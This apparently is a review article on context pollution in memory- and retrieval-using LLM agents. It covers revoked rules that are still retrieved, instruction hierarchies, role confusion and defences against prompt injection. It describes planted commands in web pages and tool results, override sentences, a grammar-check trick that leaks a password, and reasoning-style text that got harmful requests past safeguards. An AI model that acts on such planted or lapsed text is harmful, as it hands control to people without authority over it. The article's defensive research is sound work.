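# Context pollution in AI systems with retrieval and memory: how distribution shift leads models to obey stale, retrieved or quoted text, and the controls proposed against it

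## What context pollution is and where distribution shift comes in

A large language model (LLM) generates its output from the text in its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) present when the model generates. In a simple chat, the context holds a few messages. In an agent, which is an LLM that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, it also holds web pages, documents, tool results and notes that the system saved days or months earlier. Context pollution is text in the context that makes the model's answer or action worse than it would be without that text. In the worst cases, the text steers an action it has no authority to steer, as when the model follows an outdated policy, a command quoted in an email or its own note from last week.

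Persistent memory makes the problem harder to contain. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, compares agents that keep state with agents that reset after every task. The designer of an agent that resets can argue for its safety one task at a time, by showing that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That argument fails once a stored record can authorise a later action, because harmful text may already be in memory when a clean prompt arrives. The survey also finds that research has concentrated on accumulating and retrieving state, with less work on governing, repairing or discarding it.

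### The path from a source to an action

At a hypothetical software company, engineers release code with the help of an LLM-based deployment assistant. In January the head of engineering decides that a production release needs only one reviewer. In March, after an outage, she replaces that rule with one requiring two reviewers. In June an engineer asks the assistant to release a payment-service fix that has one approval. The assistant should refuse. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests real memory products with a very similar pair of rules.

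Text travels to the assistant's decision in stages.

1. **Source.** The two rules begin as messages in the company's chat. Other text comes from tickets, logs, code comments and web pages, some of it by people outside the company.
2. **Writing.** One model call, the memory writer, turns this history into short records. It may store "one reviewer suffices" and drop a qualification that stood beside it.
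3. **Storage.** The memory store keeps each record with some metadata, such as a date, a source, or a mark that a newer rule has replaced it.
4. **Retrieval.** When the engineer asks her question, the store ranks its records by similarity to the question and returns the closest few (ten, in the tests by Shen and colleagues). Both rules concern reviewers and releases, so both rank high.
5. **Assembly.** The application pastes the retrieved records into one prompt, together with its own instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. Labels mark which stretch came from where.
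6. **Action.** Another model call, the executor, reads the prompt and approves or refuses the release.
7. **Writing back.** The assistant saves a note about what it did. If it approved, the store now holds "released payment fix with one approval", which in July will look like a precedent.

Ding and colleagues put a validation step after writing, which they call the missing gate. Their path also has a return half, in which a system updates, forgets and audits its records and sometimes rolls back what followed from them. Rollback is the capability they find least often.

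In what Shen and colleagues call the standard application pattern, the agent gets only the text of each record, while the date and revocation mark stay in the database. The executor then receives two sentences about reviewers, with nothing to show that one of them lapsed in March.

### What people mean by the phrase

Authors use "context pollution" for different things. An Anthropic post mentions it alongside concerns about relevance. The post describes a model's attention as a budget that every added token depletes, and therefore advises finding the smallest set of useful tokens. Pollution in this sense means clutter, such as two hundred lines of old build logs, even if every line is accurate and nobody could mistake them for an instruction.

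*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's own earlier answers as the polluting text. It sorts the resulting errors into five types. A model may keep an earlier reading of the task after the user has corrected it, or carry over old code, a false fact, a formula or a habit of reasoning. In one example, a user asks for code that uses one data-analysis method and later asks for a different method, but the model keeps a setting that made sense only for the first. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated filler of equal length, the errors they retested disappeared, so extra text alone does not seem to explain such errors.

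A third body of work concerns untrusted text that a model takes as an instruction. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy challenge* attributes several kinds of misbehaviour to this cause, including prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in content that a model will read. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) has its own term for a related problem, in which a system stores unsafe context and reuses it in later model calls. Other vocabulary is unsettled too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that the same retrieved passage is called "evidence" in work on attribution, "context" in work on retrieval and "taint source" in security.

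The most exact definition concerns the model's own answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) writes $U_t$ for the user's messages up to turn $t$ (with the system message, if there is one) and $A_{t-1}$ for the assistant's earlier messages. Pollution is then the situation in which, averaged over many cases,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid U_t) > \Pr(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}).$$

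The model is less likely to answer correctly with its earlier messages in the context than without them. According to the paper, each assistant message reflects how the model understood the task at that point, and later user messages may have made that understanding outdated. Suppose the deployment assistant decides early on that the payment fix is an emergency and that a shorter procedure applies. The engineer corrects this, but four turns later the assistant's plan still follows the shorter procedure because it builds on the original statement, which is still in the context.

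The inequality holds on average, so it doesn't justify discarding the history. If the engineer asks the assistant to shorten the second paragraph of the release notes it drafted, the right answer depends on an earlier assistant message, and the task is impossible without it.

One can extend the inequality to any passage $z$ in a context $C$ by asking whether the model does better with $C$ or with $C$ minus $z$, which gives the general definition of pollution at the start of this section. This definition still leaves out whether the passage's writer has the authority to give instructions. Suppose a contractor with no say over releases writes "hold this until Monday" in a ticket, the assistant complies, and the release would have failed on Friday. The comment improved the outcome, so by the inequality it was not pollution. But an assistant that takes orders from ticket comments has a serious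 defect, and the next commenter may want the opposite. Wang and colleagues draw the underlying distinction in their account of agent records, where they say that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it.

### Authority and role

Authority is a text's standing to direct what the system does. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a related term, instruction privilege, as the level of authority an instruction gets from the system designer's trust in its source. The authority of a stored record also depends on time. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) distinguishes a memory's utility (how useful it would be if used) from its authority (whether the system may use it for the present answer). The January rule illustrates the difference. It is close to the engineer's question and accurately records what the head of engineering decided, but by June it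 has no authority over releases.

Old text can still have authority. If an auditor asks which rule applied to a release in February, the January record should settle the answer. Shu set aside a planned main experiment partly because its labelling had treated text as inadmissible for being old.

Most systems express authority through roles, which are labels (system, user, assistant or tool) that mark where each part of the context came from. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the usual scheme, in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should prioritize the higher one when instructions conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system, user, conversation history, then tool. It adds that no message is inherently an instruction or data. An email that contains a request is material to report when the user wants a summary of her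 inbox, but the same email can count as a directive in a different conversation.

A message's role is a rough proxy for its authority. In its May 2024 guidance on model behaviour, OpenAI (2024) explained that the application sets the role, not the model, and that the "user" role covers both end users' words and any other data a developer wants to supply. A pasted email can therefore carry the user role even though a stranger wrote it. For such cases, the guidance said that models should treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, a rule that the blogger thezvi quotes with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. But the rule depends on the model still being able to see where the quotation begins and ends. If the deployment assistant's developer pastes retrieved records straight into the system message, a ticket comment stored in memory gets the role with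 the most authority.

### Distribution shift

A model acquires its behaviour from examples. Write $x$ for everything in the prompt and $y$ for the right output. Then $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$ describes how often each pairing occurs in the data that developers used to train or tune the system, and $p_{\text{use}}(x, y)$ how often it occurs in service. Distribution shift is a difference between the two:

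$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x, y).$$

Because $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the distributions can differ in their inputs, in the correct answers for given inputs, or in both.

The deployment assistant's inputs change when the company connects it to the ticketing system. Its tool results now contain sentences such as "approve everything from this branch", which may have been rare in tool results during training. The right response has not changed, because the people who write ticket comments still have no power over releases. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training is called out-of-distribution. An input can be out-of-distribution because of its length alone. An Anthropic post says that short sequences are usually more common than long ones in training data, so models have less practice with connections that span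 a long context. The post offers this as an engineer's explanation and does not test it.

In March the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes, which is usually called concept shift. A request to release a fix with one approval should have been granted in February, but the same request should now be refused.

Which of these has occurred depends on what counts as part of $x$. If the prompt contains only the engineer's request, the right answer changed in March. If it also contains both rules with their dates, the mapping from prompt to answer has stayed the same (apply the latest rule), and only the prompt is new. Adding the dates turns a problem that no model could solve from its input into one that a competent model should solve.

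A model generalises when it applies learned behaviour to inputs that were not in its training data, and every useful model does this. Unsafe generalisation is generalisation that causes harm. For example, a model that learned to carry out its user's commands might follow text in a ticket comment because it is phrased as a command. The model may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right answer in training but wasn't the reason it was right. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites an example from earlier work, in which researchers trained probes to read roles from a model's internal activity and the probes assigned injected text to whichever role it sounded like.

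### Did the prompt contain what the model needed?

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the prompt contained what the model needed to tell valid text from invalid text, the failure lies in how the model generalises. Otherwise, the surrounding software removed that information, and a better model would also have had to guess.

Suppose the assistants at 100 companies all retrieve the same two undated sentences, one requiring a single reviewer and the other requiring two. Seventy companies tightened their rule, as in the running example, and thirty relaxed it. Because the prompts are identical, an assistant that always enforces two reviewers applies the current rule at 70 companies, and no assistant that must pick a rule can expect to do better. Further training cannot improve on that result, but a date on each sentence would let the assistant tell which rule is current.

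| In the deployment example | What the prompt contained | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|
| The January rule arrives as bare text and the assistant approves | Two contradictory rules, no dates | Software that left the dates behind |
| The January rule arrives marked "replaced in March" and the assistant approves | The rule and its status | The model |
| A ticket comment demands approval and the assistant complies | The comment, labelled as a tool result | The model |
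| The application pastes the same comment into the system message | The comment under a false label | Software that assigned the label |
| The memory writer drops "test servers only" from a rule, and the assistant applies the rule to production | A rule without its limit | The writing step |

The last row needs a qualification, because the memory writer is usually also an LLM. The executor had no access to the missing words, but the writer had them in its prompt and left them out. We therefore have to ask the question separately for each model call.

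A "no" doesn't entirely excuse the executor either. When two undated rules contradict each other, a cautious assistant could notice the conflict and ask the engineer which one holds. The ceiling of 70 applies only to an assistant that has to choose. Experiments can leave out the option of asking, as Shen and colleagues did by giving their agents a choice between a safe and an unsafe action. In four of their nine scenarios, nothing in the prompt favoured either text. In the other five, the system prompt forbade the unsafe action outright, so an agent that took it had the information it needed to choose correctly.

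### Three families of control

Admission control is a rule for which text may enter the store and which stored text may enter the context. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) separates this decision from the choice of how to word and arrange the admitted text. Provenance is a record of where a piece of text came from and what it derives from, so that software outside the model can limit what text from an untrusted source may influence. Revocation withdraws the authority of a record that was once valid. Shen and colleagues tested five memory products, and none enforced revocation in every case. No check of origin can replace revocation, because the January rule did come from the head of engineering and would pass such a check even after being revoked.

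## How a model learns which text to obey

An application uses role labels to mark where the system message ends and a tool result begins, but the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens. It treats the labels differently only to the extent that it was trained to. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of that time to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's privileges. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, was to train the model on examples in which the source of an instruction affects whether the model should follow it.

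### Training a hierarchy

The usual ranking puts system instructions first, then user instructions, then tool instructions. Under this ranking, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones, and ignore it if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them.

Wallace and colleagues made examples of compatible instructions by splitting a request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", into parts and spreading them over the levels. They trained the model to respond to the parts as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. They also rewarded a second model for confusing the first, and used it to write commands to plant in search results.

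Wallace and colleagues say their current version treats every instruction in a search result as conflicting. This rule is crude because a tool result can contain instructions the assistant ought to follow. For example, if an engineer asks the deployment assistant to work through the release checklist on the company wiki, the checklist arrives as a tool result.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including commands in the output of tools other than a browser. The model also refused some harmless prompts more often, mainly ones that resembled attacks or asked about the system message. The team inferred from the results on unseen attacks that the model had internalised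 the hierarchy, but later work disputes this inference.

Developers also teach a hierarchy without meaning to. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in ordinary chat logs and agent records, the privileged roles mostly hold text that the model goes on to follow. A model that has learned this pattern gives extra weight to anything under a privileged label, including a ticket comment that an application has pasted into the system message.

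Trained hierarchies have also had few levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and claims that no earlier published recipe had more than three or four.

### How a shortcut can pass for the rule

In most training data, the role label coincides with several other cues. User text tends to sound like a request and tool text like a report, the system message comes first, and certain tasks, such as "summarise the text below", nearly always appear in the system message. A model can fit the data by learning the role label or any of these other cues, and the training score barely shows which one it learned.

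Suppose a developer trains the deployment assistant on 10,000 passages, half from users and half from tools. The assistant should act on the user passages and treat the tool passages as information. Of the user passages, 99% sound like requests ("release the fix tonight"), compared with 1% of the tool passages, which are mostly log lines.

A rule based on the label gets all 10,000 passages right, while a rule that acts on whatever sounds like a request gets 99% right (4,950 user passages and 4,950 tool passages). Because the two rules disagree on only 100 passages, training does little to move the model from one to the other. The second rule would score 99% again on new passages from the same source.

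Now the company connects its ticketing system, and 40% of tool passages sound like requests. The style rule still handles 4,950 of the 5,000 user passages correctly, but it wrongly acts on 2,000 of the 5,000 tool passages, up from 50 before, so its accuracy falls to 79.5%. The label rule is still always right, despite the covariate shift.

Adding attacks to the training data may not fix this. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 tool passages with planted commands, all of which contain a phrase typical of attacks. A model that acts on requests unless they contain such a phrase now gets 10,900 of 11,000 passages right, again about 99%. But it would still act on a colleague's ticket comment that says "approve everything from this branch", because the comment isn't an attack and contains no such phrase.

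### Testing whether a model uses the role

A test that puts every attack in the user's text cannot show whether a model has learned the roles or learned what attacks look like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, therefore varied which role contained the attack. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on their own data, which followed the design of Wallace and colleagues. In their test, the system message forbids something, such as specific investment advice, and the user asks for it. The attack is a sentence telling the model to ignore the restriction, placed in either the user's message or the system message.

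The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% of the time when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training almost erased a difference that the original model made. The test was small, with a dataset of 50 samples, and refusing may be reasonable when a system message contradicts itself by setting a restriction and then cancelling it. Still, if the fine-tuning had taught the model to attend to roles, one would expect the gap to widen.

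Their main experiment used training data without any attacks, so the model could not do well by memorising them. The data had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions. The model could take each user input either as material for the task or as a separate request. One system instruction, for example, is to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user input is "What if humans could live forever?", the right output is "Hypothetical", but a model that confused the roles might start discussing immortality.

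Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these examples. They then tested it as a password checker against attacks from players of the online games Gandalf and TensorTrust. The model resisted far more of them than before, but some simple attacks still worked. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted", and it did so and output the sentence. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training data, where such tasks always came from the system.

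To test whether the model was identifying roles by task type, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. A model that used roles would have carried out the text moved from the user message to the system message, but the outputs stayed largely the same. They then added swapped examples to the training data, so that task type no longer predicted the role, and the model became more resistant to all four sets of attacks.

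| Attacks resisted by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | With swapped examples | Original examples and position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The improved model relied on a different shortcut. Many real system messages open with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before stating the task. When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the key instruction, the model often went back to following the user's text. In a simplified version of the attack, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions. The same remarks did much less damage when placed after the key instruction.

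The content of the remarks might have caused the effect, so the team tested distance separately in two ways. One test inserted blank filler. The other left the text unchanged and altered only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, the further the key instruction moved from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Apparently the model had learned to give authority to whatever came first.

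If this holds for the deployment assistant, two paragraphs about the company's values at the top of the system message could weaken the release rule below them. This would happen without an attacker, and the developer who adds the paragraphs would have no reason to expect it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers between roles are too weak a signal, because they are only a few tokens long and little pretraining text uses that format. Making the markers trainable helped only slightly. Leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages worked better. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, with $d = 512$ for the Llama model in the table. This gives every user token a signal of its role without changing the order of tokens within each message.

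As the table shows, the gap was less effective than the swapped examples against the TensorTrust attacks, and it lost five points on one Gandalf set. When the team combined the gap with the swapped examples and again put general remarks before the key instruction, models with the gap resisted more attacks than models without it. This was true of both Llama and the similarly small Gemma-2-9b-it. The Llama model's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96–97%, compared with 98% with standard fine-tuning. But the gap only marks the boundary that the application draws, so it can't correct the error if the application labels text wrongly.

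### Reading roles from a model's internal activity

When a model follows a command in a tool result, it may have mistaken the command for the user's words, or identified the source correctly and complied anyway. Outputs alone don't show which, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the model's internals. The paper builds on a distinction from Wang and colleagues between two ways a model can resist a planted command. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output and so doesn't obey it, however the command is phrased. With attack memorisation, it recognises a familiar kind of attack, which gives no protection against an unfamiliar one.

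Their instrument is a role probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from the numbers a model computes for that token partway through its processing. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for it, because label and style agree there and the probe could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took neutral web text and wrapped the same passages in each of five labels: system, user, reasoning (the model's private working before it answers), assistant and tool. Since the passages are identical, only the effect of the label can tell the probe which role is which. For a token $t$ with internal state $h_t$, the reasoning score is the probability

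$$P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

that the probe assigns to the reasoning role. The scores for the other roles work the same way.

They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average, the user's text 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. With all labels removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. With the entire conversation labelled as user text, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was 2%.

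The results were similar for user text. Ye and colleagues relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the average user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score never exceeded 20%. They also found that the system score falls steadily as text moves away from the start of the prompt, and that inserting system labels further down doesn't restore it. This fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in behavioural tests.

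Next, Ye and colleagues tested whether these scores predict an agent's behaviour. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file elsewhere. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates that varied the formatting and the stated source of the command. Over 1,000 trials, the agent complied 2% of the time in the band with the lowest user scores for the command and 70% in the band with the highest.

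The probes learned from text that differed only in its labels, yet they respond to style when labels are missing or wrong. Label and style must therefore affect overlapping parts of the model's internal activity, and in these tests style usually had the larger effect. However, a probe is itself a trained classifier, and the neutral web text used to train it rarely sounds like a model thinking aloud. Its scores on text that does could therefore be an artefact of the probe, though a pure artefact is less likely because the scores predict compliance.

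It is less clear whether the confusion causes the compliance. The score comes before the model's first word of output, so compliance can't have produced it. But templates that raise the user score might also persuade the model in another way, such as by making the command sound more official. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the score still predicted success among the templates that claimed to quote the user, and when they controlled for the claimed role. In a separate test, text that imitated a model's own reasoning got harmful requests past the model's safeguards 61% of the time, but only 10% after a rewrite that kept the argument and removed the style. This is good evidence that style causes compliance, but it doesn't show whether style does so through the quantity the probe measures.

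A high user score also doesn't guarantee that a model will obey the text. Ordinary commands planted in web pages succeeded in at most 2% of trials for nearly all the models that Ye and colleagues tested (one reached 26%), even though user-like text under a tool label tends to score as user text. They argue that models misperceive the role but still reject many of the commands because the commands resemble known attacks. If so, resistance should fail when the wording is unfamiliar. They also conclude that current resistance is memorisation, which seems too strong as a general claim because they probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a model can use both role perception and memorised attack patterns. Both of their interventions also change words in the prompt, so a more direct test of cause would keep the words fixed and change only how the model represents their role.

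### Building the role into the input

A test of that kind is possible in models whose architecture encodes each token's role. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, the word "approve" gets the same embedding in a system message as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's role from the surrounding text, including the markers between messages. Wallace and colleagues had already suggested special embeddings for different levels as future work.

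Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second learned list of numbers that depends on the token's role:

$$e = e^{\text{token}} + e^{\text{role}}.$$

Role embeddings add only four lists of numbers to the model, one for each role (system, user, data and output). Every token then carries its role, whereas special markers use a few tokens to indicate the role of a whole document. On Llama-2-13B with ordinary training data, average resistance to planted commands rose from 50.6% with special markers alone to 66.4% with role embeddings. When training included attacks, resistance to familiar attacks was already about 99%, so role embeddings could add little. When Wu and colleagues also put the planted text at the start of the data, a variation missing from the training, role embeddings raised resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. They tested only single-turn conversations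 and small models, and report limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens alone. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$. If "approve" has the embedding $(3, 1)$ as an instruction, it becomes $(-1, 3)$ as data. The two embeddings are at right angles, so the model can tell instructions and data apart, starting at the first layer. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to the rotated embeddings, and Zverev and colleagues used ordinary examples for this, with no attacks among them.

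The ASIDE paper measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Across six models, ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over a standard model with markers and an explanatory prompt. The success rate of commands planted in emails, web pages and similar text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on average, and in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On another benchmark it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on a variant with the command at both ends of the data from 45% to 36%. Some models got worse on individual tests; for Llama 2 7B, the success rate on that last variant rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

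Zverev and colleagues also tested the role embeddings of Wu and colleagues and found almost no average benefit against planted commands. Both teams used Llama 2 13B, similar training data and the same family of attacks, so the size of the gain Wu and colleagues reported may depend on details of the training. Zverev and colleagues offer a reason why role embeddings and ASIDE might differ. With both methods, a probe could perfectly separate instructions from data at the input, but in later layers the separation declined to about the level of a standard model with role embeddings and stayed higher with ASIDE.

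They also ran an experiment on an ASIDE model in which they kept the words of each prompt fixed. The prompts had an instruction hidden in the data, and they removed the rotation from that instruction's tokens alone. The model then carried out the instruction almost twice as often, so the representation of the role clearly affects behaviour in ASIDE models. Because those models were fine-tuned with the rotation, the result supports the account by Ye and colleagues of ordinary models only by analogy.

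ASIDE requires the application to label text as instruction or data before the model runs. An email client can do this easily. The right label is less clear in the deployment example, where the January and March rules both come from memory. If the application marks both as data, the rotation doesn't help the assistant choose between them. If it marks memories as instructions because some of them record real policies, the lapsed rule gets the same status as the current one. Zverev and colleagues restrict their tests to single exchanges, where the roles of instruction and data are well defined.

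### Is a perfect separation possible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can guarantee that a standard model will keep instructions separate from data. Their theorem covers models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same internal space, have nothing in their architecture that enforces the separation, and use that same processing to make the decisions that matter (whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory).

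The property they want to guarantee is that rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes such a decision. Write $s$ for the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ for two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $D$ for the model's decision, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to each possible decision. Then the requirement is

$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; D(s, u) = D(s, u').$$

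The argument has three steps.

1. **Source.** The model must infer from its internal states whether text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$, where $TV$ measures how far apart the states for the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a state that "looks trusted" occurs for 95% of trusted and 3% of untrusted passages, and the model has nothing else to go on. Then $TV = 0.92$, and even the best rule errs 4% of the time.
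2. **Influence.** A useful model has to draw on the user's text and documents when it decides what to do, so untrusted text enters the computation behind its decisions.
3. **Coverage.** One can reword a text in endlessly many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them. Good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The proof by Pant and colleagues depends mostly on its third step, which correctly shows that training alone can't guarantee that a model meets the requirement. The same is true of nearly any system that learns from examples. But the proof concludes that the requirement fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow from the fact that nobody has checked the pair. A model whose weights make it refuse every release would be useless, but it would satisfy the requirement and can meet all three conditions, so those conditions don't make the requirement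 impossible to satisfy. A mathematical analysis of a model's weights could also in principle give a guarantee that examples can't, though this is a remote prospect for large models.

The first step requires the internal states for the two kinds of text to overlap. The embeddings of single words clearly do, because a word such as "approve" has the same embedding in both. For later layers, where context has altered the states, Pant and colleagues assume overlap. In support, they measure the distance between the average states for system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, which is 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 near the output. But a moderate distance between averages doesn't establish overlap, since two groups can lie fairly close together without sharing any points.

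More important for context pollution, the requirement covers only the wording of untrusted text, so its meaning can still influence decisions. An assistant that obeys every ticket comment, however it is worded, meets the requirement, and so does one that always applies the lapsed January rule. Even a model guaranteed to meet the requirement could therefore act on text that has no authority.

Pant and colleagues treat ASIDE as an example of the separation they call for, which seems generous. An outsider can't forge the rotation, but the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers and influence the same decisions, and planted commands still succeeded in 4.9% to 36% of cases on average. ASIDE makes the source of text easier to recognise but doesn't enforce anything, so it seems to fall under the theorem by the paper's own second condition.

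Training can reduce the risk but should not be the only protection, as Pant and colleagues also state. They explicitly exclude systems in which something outside the model makes the decision. Information-flow control works this way, by restricting what data from each source may influence. A simpler example is a release service that counts approvals itself and rejects any release with fewer than two. A ticket comment can still mislead the assistant into requesting such a release, but the service will reject the request however it is worded. The company still has to keep the service's rule up to date. If nobody changed the required number from one to two in March, the payment fix goes out with a single approval.

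## How trained defences behave on unfamiliar input

Many developers train for resistance to planted commands, a narrower goal than a full instruction hierarchy. Some fine-tune the model to ignore instructions inside data. Others leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a separate classifier that blocks suspicious text before it reaches the model.

StruQ fine-tunes a model on prompts that keep instructions and data in separate fields, marked with reserved delimiters, so that the model gives priority to the instruction field. SecAlign adds pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the answer that does the intended task over the one that obeys a command planted in the data. Meta SecAlign extends this approach to larger models with a recipe called SecAlign++.

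A detector gives each input a score, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. A detector guarding the deployment assistant might miss a command planted in a ticket, or it might raise a false alarm on an engineer's question about how such attacks work. Developers usually report a single figure, $F_1$, measured on text from the same sources as the training data. It combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of injections that the detector catches):

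$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

### Position, trigger words and topic

In the training data for these defences, planted commands often come late in the prompt, contain stock phrases and cover a narrow range of topics. A model can learn to reject any text with those features, even when nobody planted it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* using harmless prompts, so every rejection was a mistake.

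A position test put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On questions from 57 subjects, an undefended Mistral model failed to give a valid answer to 2.3% of the second questions, compared with 62.2% after StruQ training and 89.6% after SecAlign training. Accuracy on the second questions fell from 48.6% to 19.1% with StruQ and 3.8% with SecAlign, although both defended versions still answered about 98% of the first questions.

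With Llama 3, StruQ raised the share of unanswered second questions from 4% to 90%, and SecAlign raised it to 34%. These figures are harder to interpret because the Llama prompt put the second question in the data field, where the defences train models not to follow instructions. The Mistral prompt put both questions in one instruction, so this training doesn't explain the Mistral results.

Another weakness of both comparisons is that the undefended figures come from questions asked one at a time. But Li and colleagues also tested Mistral, with and without StruQ training, on prompts containing five questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the defended model's answer rate dropped sharply from the second question on. An engineer who asks the deployment assistant to check the approvals and then draft the release notes could run into the same problem.

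To test the effect of trigger words, the team ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, then removed the words and ran the detectors again. The false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's detector, from 58.5% to 47.7% for Lakera Guard and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Meta's PromptGuard 2. The other two detectors flagged most of the prompts with or without the words.

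The paper's main figure, an increase of up to 50% from a trigger word, seems too high because it compares the trigger prompts with a different set of ordinary prompts, which may differ in other ways. The evidence is also weaker for fine-tuned models, which the team asked to judge whether each prompt was an injection. SecAlign raised the false alarm rate from 7.1% to 15.9% with Llama 3 but lowered it from 2.7% to zero with Mistral.

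Li and colleagues also report a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar topics. Llama 3's average accuracy over three sets of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. But they did not compare these results with familiar topics, and five of the six averages match those from the two-question test, so the loss could come from position alone.

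### New subjects and new formats

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how detectors handle changes in subject and format, counting missed injections and false alarms separately. They trained three detectors themselves, and the best, based on the language model DeBERTa-v3, reached an $F_1$ of 0.988 on ordinary test data.

Their domain-shift set has 2,000 items, with 250 harmless texts and 250 injections in each of four fields. The harmless texts come from public collections used nowhere else in the benchmark, such as judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o-mini wrote the injections in each field's vocabulary. The table shows results for DistilBERT, a small neural detector, and for a simpler classifier that weighs words and word pairs.

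| Field | DistilBERT: missed injections | DistilBERT: false alarms | Word classifier: missed injections | Word classifier: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed over half of the injections about code and flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts. The legal figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over five training runs. Still, a combined score would hide that the detector lets attacks through in one field and blocks ordinary work in another. The detector would protect the deployment assistant poorly, because that assistant mostly handles text about code.

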